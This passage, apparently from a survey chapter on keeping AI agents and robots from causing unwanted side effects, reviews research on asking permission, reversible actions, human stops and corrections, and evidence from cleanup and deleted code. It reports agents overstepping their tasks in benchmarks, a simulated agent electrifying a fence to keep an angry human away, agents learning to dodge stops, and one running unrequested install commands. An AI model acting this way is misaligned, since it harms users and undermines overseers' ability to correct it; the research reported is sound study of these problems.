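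To choose among the relevant features, Zhang and colleagues use *regret*, which is how much worse the robot does after its question than it would have done after a better one. Suppose the robot may ask about $k$ features. Let $u(q,c)$ be the value of its best permitted plan if it asks about the features in $q$ and the user would allow changes to those in $c$. The maximum regret of asking about $q$ is

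$$MR(q)=\max_{q',\,c}\big[u(q',c)-u(q,c)\big]$$

where $q'$ is any other set of $k$ features. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the robot already has permission for a route of 20 steps. The carpet route takes 10 steps, the door route takes 13, and the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the door would have been fine. The robot then walks 20 steps instead of 13, a regret of 7. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that only the carpet would have been fine, and the regret is 10. The robot therefore asks about the carpet, because the worst-case regret is smaller.

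A robot can use this method without knowing how likely each answer is, so it suits a robot that is new to a house. The robot also doesn't have to find the best question to be safe, because even if it asks a poor one, it changes nothing without permission. In simulated six-by-six rooms with ten carpets, the method always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and was faster than a search through every combination. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant carpets.

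Sometimes the robot has no permitted plan to begin with. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, had the robot ask one question at a time until it either has permission for a complete plan or knows that no safe plan exists. One of their examples works like this: two routes go through the same door, after which one crosses a carpet and the other requires moving a box. The robot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it may open the door, and a 60 percent chance each for the carpet and the box. The carpet looks like a good place to start because the user is more likely to say yes. But a "no" about the door rules out both routes at once, so the robot should ask about that first. It then needs only

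$$1 + 0.5 \times (1 + 0.4) = 1.7$$

questions on average, compared with 2.24 if it starts with the carpet.

Both methods assume that the robot has a complete list of features, knows what each action will change and gets correct answers. A robot whose model has no feature for dirt will cross the carpet without asking. In the basic version, the robot learns nothing about other features from an answer about one, so a robot with permission to dirty one carpet still doesn't know whether it may dirty the next.

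An agent can also ask the user about imagined behaviour, so that the user can object to a harm before the agent causes it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2020) describes an agent that does this using a model of its environment.

### When a question is worth asking

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a change will have an unwelcome effect, which would take 60 minutes to repair. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected cost is $0.05 \times 60 = 3$ minutes. A question takes one minute of the user's time, so the agent should ask. More generally, it should ask when

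$$p \times C \times a > q$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the effect is unwelcome, $C$ is the trouble of repairing it, $a$ is the share of unwelcome effects that the user's answer would prevent, and $q$ is the trouble the question causes. If the user always catches the problem, $a$ is 1 and the agent should ask whenever $p$ is above 1/60, or about 1.7 percent.

Asking can take more time than it saves if the agent does it often. Suppose the agent faces 40 doubtful changes in a day, five with the 5 percent risk and 35 with a 0.1 percent risk. Asking about all 40 would take 40 minutes and save about 17 minutes, while asking about only the five riskier ones would take 5 minutes and save 15.

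Each question may also take more of the user's time than the minute needed to answer it, because it interrupts other work. If it takes four minutes in total, even the 5 percent risk does not justify a question. A user who gets 40 requests a day may also stop reading them properly. If the answers then prevent only a quarter of unwelcome effects, a question about a 5 percent risk saves 0.75 minutes on average and takes at least one.

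*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61 percent did the same. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they did receive.

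The developers did want agents to check in at certain points. The most popular point, chosen by 65 percent, was before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted agents to ask when instructions were ambiguous. In the formula, $C$ is high in the first case and $p$ in the second. Preferences also reflected experience. Among developers who stepped in when agents changed more than they were asked to, 59 percent wanted a check-in whenever the agent departed from its plan, compared with 34 percent of the others.

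How much freedom developers gave their agents depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work, so a single threshold for when an agent should ask before acting will not suit everyone. This finding comes from an unrepresentative sample of developers describing their own habits.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tested what happens when agents ask more often. Three models repeated 115 of the tasks with two extra instructions. The first was to stop and ask before changing anything the user had not named or contacting anyone outside the workspace. The second was to list every planned change before making any.

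| Model | Violations, no extra instruction | Violations, ask first | Violations, list first | Completed, no extra instruction | Completed, ask first | Completed, list first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% | 12.2% | 20.0% | 93.9% | 80.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 97.4% | 84.3% | 95.7% |

Asking first prevented 52 to 71 percent of the violations and lowered task completion by 13 to 17 points. The drop in completion would probably be smaller in practice, because nobody answered the agent's questions in the test, and tasks it could have finished after a short reply counted as failures. Listing the changes lowered completion less, but the fall in violations was statistically clear only for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

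Some products build the pause into the software around the model. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1 percent of runs inside OpenHands, a coding agent that stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7 percent inside Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks across the models that both products used. But *SNARE* found the opposite for the same model, with rates of 42.8 percent in OpenHands and 19.6 percent in Claude Code. Part of the difference may come from *SNARE* counting unexpected files, but it is still unclear whether OpenHands's pauses make it safer.

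*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that, in general, an agent must either keep asking its supervisor at a steady rate or eventually face a near-certain catastrophe. The rate can fall towards zero only if the supervisor's decisions follow a pattern that the agent can learn.

### Changes the agent can undo

An agent can also make its mistakes easier to undo. If it moves the old settings file to a temporary folder instead of deleting it, putting it back might take two minutes. A 5 percent risk of having to do so adds only 0.1 minutes of work on average, so a one-minute question isn't worthwhile. If deleting the file would cause 100 hours of extra work, the agent should ask whenever the risk is above 1 in 6,000.

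*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) builds a preference for reversible actions into planning. The agent first computes the best policy for returning to its starting state. It then looks for the most useful way to explore that keeps the chance of returning at or above a threshold, $\delta$. In a simulation, an explorer avoided an area where it had much more to learn when $\delta = 1$, but went there when the threshold was lower. It also avoided a safe route at first because it hadn't seen enough of the map to know it could get back.

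An agent that can go back may still have caused harm. A robot can return to its starting point but leave a dirty rug behind, and an agent cannot take back an email that a customer has read. Zhang and colleagues allow for *revertible* features, which the robot may change if it restores them before the task ends. A door could be revertible, but a cat might escape while the door is open.

When an agent can neither ask about a change nor undo it, designers can temporarily penalize all changes, then lower the penalty for particular kinds as reactions show that people don't mind them.

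### A person who blocks dangerous actions

An agent can also learn by trial and error while a person watches and blocks anything dangerous. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this on Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person oversaw the agent for four hours and blocked certain actions, such as shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders. A second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the blocking. This prevented all the forbidden actions that were simple to recognise, without slowing the agent's learning. It prevented only some of the more complex ones, and the agent found situations that the second program misjudged.

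Four hours is not much, but Saunders and colleagues calculated that harder environments would require more human labour than is feasible. The rarer a danger is, the longer a person has to watch to provide enough examples of it. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous and the program needs 100 examples, the person has to watch a million actions, which takes about 278 hours at one per second.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57 percent of developers said they watched their agent's output and intervened when necessary. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked (51 percent). Only 34 percent said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, so an agent that treats every interruption as a sign of danger will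 often be wrong.

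## Reading corrections and stops as evidence

An agent can treat praise and scolding as points to maximize or as evidence about what the person wants. An agent that only counts points has a reason to prevent the reaction rather than the harm. Wichers's simulated agent did this when it switched on an electric fence to keep an angry human away from its apples. If it had treated the anger as evidence, it would have taken fewer apples.

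### Why reactions make a poor score

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which of the two uses people have in mind when they teach. In their example, a dog's owner wants him to walk up a path to the house without stepping in the flower beds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. The dog ends up in the house if he takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", but if he only wants biscuits, he does better to walk forwards, go back and walk forwards again. On a five-step path, going inside earns him five biscuits, while going back and forth earns one for every two steps for as long as the owner keeps giving them out.

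An owner who meant the biscuits as an incentive would avoid this loop, for example by giving them only at the door. In three sets of experiments with virtual dogs, Ho and colleagues found that people had a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as signals rather than as incentives. Two earlier experiments, described in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, also suggested this bias. People also seem to expect others to interpret punishment as a signal. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

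A reaction also depends on what the person has come to expect from the agent. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a green area. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, with negative ratings as punishments and positive ones as rewards. For two rounds, each dog either cut through the green area, took a roundabout route that avoided it, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout route. On average, participants rewarded the first step of that round if their dog had previously crossed the green area (9.8), but punished it if the dog had taken the roundabout route (−18.3) or the best one (−10.8).

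An owner might praise a robot for dirtying only a corner of the rug if it dirtied the whole rug the day before. If the robot records the praise as a fixed score, it will keep dirtying the corner.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better it is than the agent's usual behaviour:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

As before, $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward expected after an action. Here, $V(s)$ is the total expected if the agent behaves as usual. Suppose crossing the green area is worth 2, the roundabout route 6 and the best route 10. The roundabout route then has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually crosses the green area and −4 for one that usually takes the best route. For a dog that always takes the roundabout route, the advantage is zero, but participants punished that dog too. Perhaps they expected two rounds of training to have had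 some effect.

Under this model, praise fades as the agent improves, because good behaviour becomes normal. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, although this may be partly because trainers get tired. If an agent counted praise as points, its score would fall, and it might abandon behaviour that people were happy with.

### A common formula for different reactions

Jeon and colleagues treat every reaction as a choice. The person picks one option from a set, and each option stands for some way the robot could behave. If $\xi_c$ is the behaviour that option $c$ stands for and $r$ is the person's reward function, the probability of choosing $c$ is

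$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_c)\big)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_{c'})\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero the choice is random, and when it is very large the person almost always picks the best option. To use the formula, a designer has to decide what the options were and which behaviour each one stands for.

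| Reaction | What the person chose from | Behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Physical correction | Every push they could have given | The planned route, bent to pass through the corrected point |
| Stop | Stopping the robot or doing nothing | What the robot has done so far, followed by standing still |
| Doing nothing | Stopping the robot or doing nothing | The route the robot had planned |
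| Scolding | Praise or scolding | The route the person had expected |

Suppose a robot is about to push a box over a rug. Delivering the box is worth 4 to the owner, and the route involves three pushes over the rug. The robot thinks it equally likely that she minds each push by 2 or doesn't mind at all. If she minds, carrying on is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to her, and if she doesn't, it is worth 4. Standing still is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$, the chance that she stops the robot is

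$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{-2}}\approx 0.88 \quad\text{if she minds,}\qquad \frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+e^{4}}\approx 0.02\quad\text{if she doesn't.}$$

A stop therefore raises the probability that she minds from 0.5 to 0.98. If she does nothing, the probability falls to 0.11, so her silence is evidence too. If there is only an even chance that she was watching, her silence is much weaker evidence and lowers the probability only to 0.36. The strength of the evidence also depends on $\beta$. If an owner's reactions are close to random, with $\beta = 0.1$, a stop raises the probability only to 0.58.

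The robot can draw a wrong conclusion if it is mistaken about which reactions were available to the owner. Suppose she is in another room and can stop the robot from her phone but cannot steer it. If the robot assumes she could have pushed it onto the bare floor, it may conclude that she would rather have no delivery than a detour. If she could have pushed it, her choice to stop it instead is evidence that a small change of route was not enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between kinds of reaction a "meta-choice".

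### Learning from a push

Most robot arms that work near people give way when someone pushes them, then return to their original plan. If such a robot carries coffee over a laptop, someone has to keep pushing the arm away. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) brings together work from 2017 onwards on robots that instead learn from the push and change the rest of their route.

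The robot first converts the push into a complete route. It moves the point where the person pushed and bends the neighbouring points smoothly with it, keeping the start and finish fixed. Call the original route $\xi_R$ and the bent one $\xi_H$. If $\Phi(\xi)$ lists the feature totals along a route and $\theta$ lists their weights, the person's reward for a route is $\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$. Losey and colleagues assume that the person wants a better route but also wants to push as little as possible. After an approximation that removes the sum over all possible pushes, the probability of the push is

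$$P(\xi_H\mid\xi_R,\theta)\approx\exp\big(\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_H)-\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi_R)-\lambda\lVert\xi_H-\xi_R\rVert^2\big)$$

The last term is the effort of pushing. It doesn't contain $\theta$, so the robot can ignore it when it looks for the best weights. The robot also starts from its current weights, $\hat\theta$, and counts large departures from them as unlikely. It therefore looks for the $\theta$ that maximises

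$$\theta\cdot\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far one push can move the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+\alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H)-\Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

The weight on a feature goes up if the bent route has more of that feature than the original, and down if it has less.

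For example, suppose a robot carrying coffee has one feature for the cup's height above the table and another for its tilt. It gives height a weight of 0 and tilt a weight of −0.5, so it already tries to keep the cup upright but doesn't care how high it carries it. The owner wants the cup lower and pushes the arm down. This reduces the height total from 0.8 to 0.3, but her hand also twists the wrist, which raises the tilt total from 0.1 to 0.3. With $\alpha=1$, the new weights are

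$$\begin{aligned}\text{height: } & 0+(0.3-0.8)=-0.5\\ \text{tilt: } & -0.5+(0.3-0.1)=-0.3\end{aligned}$$

The robot has learned to carry the cup lower, as she wanted, but it now also penalizes spilling less heavily. Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that each push is meant to correct one feature, and updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. The height weight then becomes −0.5, as before, and the tilt weight stays at −0.5.

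The difference can change what the robot does next. Suppose one route has a height of 0.3 and a tilt of 0.1, and another has a height of 0.1 and a tilt of 0.4. If the robot has updated both weights, the routes score −0.18 and −0.17, and it chooses the second, which tilts the cup more. If it has updated only the height weight, they score −0.20 and −0.25, and it chooses the first, which keeps the cup more upright.

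The one-feature rule fails if the person accidentally changes another feature more than the one they mean to correct. If the twist had raised the tilt total by 0.6, the robot would have updated tilt and learned nothing about height. Both rules also need a feature for whatever the person is correcting, and a robot in a new home may not have one.

### What happened when people pushed robots

Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation where the person's pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body. The simulated person had to correct the robot in an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. When the pushes were exact, the two rules gave the same result.

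In a first study with real people, ten participants pushed a robot arm to correct it when it tilted a cup, held it too high or carried it over a laptop. When the arm learned from the pushes, participants used less force, spent less time correcting it and got better routes than when it gave way and then returned to its plan. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the arm that didn't learn, but they did not find it more predictable.

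A second study, with twelve participants, compared the two learning rules. When both the height and tilt weights were wrong at the start, updating one feature at a time brought the weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height weight was wrong, this rule left the robot better on tilt but worse on height. In both tasks, the one-feature rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what they had taught the robot. The rule did not reduce the time or force participants used.

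Nearly all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which route to aim for so that there would be correct weights to compare the learned ones with. The studies therefore show that a robot can recover a known preference from imperfect pushes. They are weaker evidence about people who have not yet worked out what they want.

Both rules treat each push as a separate piece of evidence, which can mislead the robot when a correction takes several steps. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm away from the water but squeezes or stretches the bag, and the second moves the other arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that considers the first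 push alone may conclude that the person doesn't mind crushed groceries.

Li and colleagues score the whole sequence. If $\xi_i$ is the route after push $i$ and $a_i$ is the push itself, the score for $K$ pushes is

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\rho^{K-i}R(\xi_i;\theta)-\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert a_i\rVert^2$$

The first part rewards good routes along the way as well as at the end, and $\rho$ controls how much the earlier routes count. The second part subtracts effort. A set of weights explains the person's pushes well if those pushes score nearly as high as the best sequence someone with those weights could have given.

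Nine people corrected the two arms, and the robot had to work out which of three sets of preferences they were expressing. It was right 82 percent of the time when it considered the whole sequence of corrections, 53 percent when it compared only the first and last routes, and 31 percent when it treated each push separately. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time, so treating the pushes separately didn't help in this task. In a simpler simulated task with a single robot, the final route was about as informative as the sequence. Considering the sequence helps when a person can't fix everything at once, which is probably common with side effects.

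### What a stop leaves open

A push indicates what to do instead, while a stop only rules something out. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows the consequence with a simulated spacecraft that has to land. A supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. If the spacecraft learns only to avoid stops, it can learn to stay away from the ground altogether.

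How much an agent can learn from stops depends on when the supervisor uses them. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If they stop only one dangerous action in one situation, a huge number of policies avoid all stops, and most of them may be useless.

Pronovost and colleagues' solution is to start from a policy that already knows something about the task and change it no more than the stops require. Their method, called RIFT, subtracts a point for every stop and also penalises departures from the original policy, with a weight of $\omega$:

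$$\text{score}=-(\text{stops})-\omega\,(\text{departure from the original policy})$$

This approach suits side effects well because the agent usually has instructions for its task but doesn't know what to avoid on the way. Its weakness is that the original policy has to be useful. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid stops, which landed successfully almost half the time, their method hardly improved it.

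Pronovost and colleagues found that a stop can change an agent's behaviour even when it carries no penalty. A stop ends the run, and an agent that treats this as the end of all future reward learns to put avoiding stops ahead of everything else. In one test with no penalty for stops, a spacecraft trained this way learned to avoid them, and its success rate fell sharply. They prevented this by having the agent estimate what would have followed if the run had continued.

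### Which action was at fault

A stop often comes some time after the action that caused it. MacGlashan and colleagues report that people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made between 6 and 24 more decisions by the time a reaction arrived. Their learning method assigns each reaction to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, and can give some of the credit or blame to the actions before that.

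The mistake that led to a stop may have come much earlier. Suppose a robot turns into a corridor where a rug covers the whole floor, and its owner stops it when it reaches the rug. She didn't object when she saw it turn, but after the turn the robot couldn't avoid the rug without going back. An agent therefore has to work out which earlier choices led to situations where a stop was likely. Reinforcement learning methods can do this by passing the penalty for a stop back from each situation to the ones before it.

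Pronovost and colleagues tested how delays affect learning by making each stop arrive a fixed number of steps late. A method that learned only to avoid stops succeeded in 62 percent of landings with no delay and in 1 percent with a delay of 32 steps. RIFT succeeded in 99 percent of landings in both cases. It still landed successfully 97 percent of the time when the supervisor missed 95 percent of the stops it should have made. Mistaken stops did more damage because they ended runs before the agent could see what came next. All the supervisors were programs, though, and people's mistakes are less regular. People may miss the same kind of harm every time.

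It can also be unclear whether a person stops a robot because of something it has done or something it was about to do. The formula of Jeon and colleagues allows only the second reading. It compares stopping with carrying on, and both options include everything the robot has done so far, so they differ only in what happens next. This fits an owner who grabs the robot just before it reaches a vase. It fits less well if she switches the robot off in annoyance after the vase has broken, when carrying on might do no further harm. A robot that always assumes she is objecting to what it was about to do would then wrongly conclude that she minds something harmless.

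### Takeovers and the absence of a stop

When a person takes over the controls, the agent gets both a stop and a correction, because it sees what the person does instead. Some methods use only the correction and imitate the person's actions. Pronovost and colleagues point out that the agent may then learn to correct its mistakes without learning to avoid them. For example, a robot could become good at driving off rugs but keep driving onto them.

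*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a robot that learns from three kinds of evidence in each session. The robot imitates what the person did during a takeover. It also learns to assign a value of 1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it was about to take. Actions that nobody interrupted have no fixed value, so the robot estimates their value from the situations they lead to. An action that tends to lead to a takeover therefore gets a lower value than one that leads to a situation the person was happy with.

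A delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor using only its cameras. The training took less than 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials of each task, compared with a robot that only imitated the same amount of human driving.

| Task | Imitation only | Learning from takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 25% | 100% |
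| Avoiding fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoiding a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |

In another test, a four-legged robot had to follow a person who made a sharp turn, which nobody had made during training. It succeeded in every trial after learning from takeovers and in none after imitation alone. This is probably partly because a person who takes over after a mistake has to show the robot how to recover from a bad position, which rarely comes up when a person drives well from start to finish.

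The tests measured whether the robot did its task without collisions, and none involved a preference the robot could not have guessed, such as keeping off a particular rug. They do suggest that a few minutes of takeovers can teach a robot a lot if a person watches the whole time.

Researchers disagree about how much to learn from the absence of a takeover. MacGlashan and colleagues' learning rule makes no change when a person gives no feedback. Expert Intervention Learning, which Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced in 2020, treats uninterrupted actions as examples to imitate. Peng and colleagues say this requires a carefully chosen cut-off, because the actions just before a takeover were also uninterrupted. They avoid the cut-off by learning from what followed each action. This seems better for side effects, where the first sign of trouble may come well after the action that caused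 it.

### From stops to forbidden actions

So far, each reaction has changed a weight, but some norms work more like prohibitions, such as a rule never to enter a child's bedroom. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) shows how to infer prohibitions from how people do a task themselves. It assumes that the robot already knows the person's goal. The robot works out which routes someone with that goal would probably take, then looks for a prohibition that would explain why the person avoided some of them.

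The best candidate prohibition rules out as many of the expected routes as possible without ruling out any the person took. Suppose 80 percent of the expected routes to the kitchen cross a rug, and a person walks there five times without crossing it. If crossing were forbidden, the person would have to choose from the other 20 percent, so each of those routes would be $1/(1-0.8)=5$ times as likely as before. Over five trips, the prohibition makes the observed behaviour $5^5=3{,}125$ times as likely. If only 10 percent of the expected routes crossed the rug, the prohibition would make the same five trips about 1.7 times as likely.

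Stops allow a similar inference. An owner might watch her robot cross the rug twice and do nothing, then stop it on the third crossing, when it also comes close to a vase. The prohibition is then more likely to concern the vase than the rug. But Scobee and Sastry's method rejects a prohibition after a single exception. If the owner crosses the rug once in a hurry, or misses one of the robot's crossings, the robot can no longer infer a ban on crossing it. A method that learns a penalty instead would only reduce the penalty after such an exception.

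### Different values can produce the same reactions

All these methods assume something about how people's reactions follow from what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, showed that behaviour alone cannot justify such an assumption, because a person's behaviour depends on their values and on how they turn those values into actions, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

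Suppose the owner in the box example stops the robot 88 percent of the time when its route has three pushes over the rug, and 12 percent of the time when it has one. If $w$ is how much she minds each push and $n$ is the number of pushes, the formula gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{stop})}{P(\text{no stop})}=\beta(nw-4)$$

The left side is about 2 for three pushes and −2 for one, which gives $\beta=1$ and $w=2$. So she apparently gives each push a penalty of 2, and two pushes would offset the value of the delivery to her.

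But she may also be reluctant to press the stop button, perhaps because restarting the robot is a nuisance. If this reluctance lowers the left side by 2, then $\beta=0.5$ and $w=4$ fit equally well:

$$0.5\,(4n-4)-2=2n-4$$

This formula is the same as the previous one for every value of $n$, so the robot can't find out which explanation is right, however long it watches her. In the second case, two pushes are far too many, and she tolerates them only because she dislikes stopping the robot.

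Stranger explanations fit too. She could like dirt, dislike deliveries and usually choose the option she likes less. Or she could have no preferences about the rug and just have a habit of pressing the button with these probabilities. The robot can't rule out all such explanations by choosing the simplest one, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some of these absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit. Scobee and Sastry note that even if a robot knew that people always act in their own interests, the same behaviour could be optimal for infinitely many reward functions. For instance, if the owner valued everything at zero, anything she did would be optimal.

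The usual reply is that a robot can combine what it learns from people's behaviour with reasonable assumptions about them. One is that people choose what they prefer more often than what they don't, which rules out the owner who prefers dirt and acts against her wishes. Another is that her habits stay roughly the same from day to day. These assumptions are modest, but they don't determine how reluctant she is to press the button.

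The robot could also ask whether she would rather have the box delivered with two pushes over the rug or not delivered at all. If she minds each push by 2, the options are equally good and she might give either answer. If she minds each push by 4, she should usually choose no delivery. She doesn't have to press the button to answer, so her dislike of pressing it doesn't affect her choice.

Jeon and colleagues give a way to combine such evidence. If the reactions are independent once the person's values are known, their probabilities multiply:

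$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n\mid r)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(c_i\mid r)$$

Each kind of reaction can have its own options and its own $\beta$, but all the reactions depend on the same reward function. In small simulated environments, Jeon and colleagues found that it was best to ask for demonstrations first, when the robot had little information about the reward, and then for comparisons between two routes to refine its estimate.

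Observing several kinds of reaction narrows down the possible explanations only if the person's habits differ between them. An owner who is too polite to stop the robot may also be too polite to say she would rather have no delivery, and the robot would then count the same politeness twice as evidence that she doesn't mind.

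## Reading cleanup, undoing and discarded work

Politeness probably distorts cleanup less than it distorts complaints and stops. An owner who is too polite to stop a robot may still brush the rug after it has gone, because she wants the rug clean whether or not the robot is there. Cleanup also takes more effort than complaining, so someone who scrubs at a mark for ten minutes has shown that they minded it enough to do that work.

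### What a repair reveals

An owner who notices a side effect and can repair it does so when living with it would bother her more than repairing it. Let $h$ be the harm of leaving the effect in place and $c$ the time needed to repair it, both in minutes of her time. If she repairs it, then $h > c$, so a mark she scrubs off in ten minutes has a harm of more than ten minutes. If she sees a mark that she could remove in ten minutes and leaves it, the harm is at most ten minutes. A robot that sees her scrub off marks that take 3 minutes but leave similar ones that take 20 can infer that the harm of each mark is between 3 and 20 minutes.

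The effort an owner puts into removing a mark is a lower bound on how much she would have minded it staying. Since she removed this one, the robot caused her about ten minutes of work, plus any annoyance before she started. The lower bound is most useful for predicting how much she would mind harm that she can't repair. If she spent ten minutes getting dirt out of one rug, she would probably mind a permanent stain on a similar rug at least as much as she minds ten minutes of cleaning.

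People don't weigh these things exactly. Jeon and colleagues' formula, with cleaning and not cleaning as the two options, gives

$$P(\text{repair})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(h-c)}}$$

With $\beta=0.5$ and a ten-minute repair, an owner who would mind the mark as much as losing 14 minutes cleans it 88 percent of the time, and one who would mind it as much as losing 6 minutes cleans it 12 percent of the time. Habit also affects cleanup, since someone who vacuums every Saturday removes the dirt whether or not she has noticed it.

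### When nobody cleans up

If nobody repairs an effect, it may be harmless, but there are other explanations. Suppose a robot leaves a mark on the rug and returns the next day. The starting probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Before the robot looks | The mark is still there | Still there, and she has seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She doesn't mind the mark | 40% | 57% | 64% |
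| She minds and would have cleaned it by now | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| She minds but hasn't noticed it | 12% | 17% | 0% |
| She minds, but less than she minds cleaning | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| She minds, but the mark is permanent | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| She minds, but leaves cleaning to someone else | 4% | 6% | 8% |

The mark's presence rules out only the second explanation, so the probability that she minds falls from 60 to 43 percent. If the robot also learns that she has seen the mark, the probability falls to 36 percent. (This assumes that she overlooks a fifth of marks, whether or not she minds them.)

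If the repair were easy, her inaction would be stronger evidence that she doesn't mind. If she had seen the mark and could remove it with one click, neither effort nor permanence would explain why it was still there, and the probability that she minds would fall to 11 percent.

### What developers keep and delete

Programmers come close to having that one click, because version control records the history of a project and lets them discard an agent's changes in seconds. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) used such histories to compile *SWE-chat*, the best record so far of what people keep and discard. The developers in the dataset chose to publish their logs from Entire.io, an open-source tool that records sessions with coding agents and links them to the code that developers save. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories, with over 229,000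 user messages and 2 million agent actions, such as editing a file or running a command.

Baumann and colleagues replayed the agents' file edits in order, labelled each line an agent had written, and checked which of those lines were in the version the developer committed (saved to the project's history). The table shows what happened to the agents' code. The last row is what remains after the other three.

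| | All sessions | Person and agent both wrote code | Agent wrote at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived into the commit | 59.4% | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Person deleted it | 29.8% | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Agent replaced it | 8.1% | 9.3% | 6.2% |
| Person rewrote it | 2.7% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

The figures leave out sessions in which the person wrote all the committed code. More code survived when the agent wrote nearly everything, but Baumann and colleagues point out that this could mean either that the code was better or that people checked it less.

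The first release of the dataset, in April 2026, gave a survival rate of 44.3 percent, which may appear in older papers. The increase since then doesn't necessarily mean that agents improved, because the number of repositories more than tripled and the share of sessions using Claude Code fell from 85 to 69 percent.

Most deletions seem to be real rejections. In 92 of 100 deletions checked by hand, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. The measured survival rate is probably too high, because the logs are missing when a developer abandons an agent's work entirely. The sample consists of early adopters, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The researchers could match only 47.7 percent of sessions unambiguously to committed code.

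The dataset also records reactions during the work. In Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and pushed back against its output in 45.7 percent, a combined 50.2 percent. Pushback includes corrections, reports that something doesn't work, and requests to undo a change. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. The pushback rate is approximate because a small language model classified the messages. On 100 human-labelled examples, the model correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79 percent of the time.

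### Why deleted code is only partly evidence about side effects

Developers often delete an agent's code because the agent did the task badly, for example by writing a bug. They may also have changed their mind about what to build. Neither reason implies that the agent changed something outside its task. To find side effects in the 29.8 percent, someone would have to compare each deleted line with the original request, which Baumann and colleagues did not do.

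The survival rate also misses many side effects. If an agent deletes a useful function and the developer restores it, the restored lines don't count as discarded agent code. Unwanted software on the developer's computer isn't counted either. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a README file, which describes a project to newcomers, but the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. This case appears in the record of interruptions but would not affect the survival rate.

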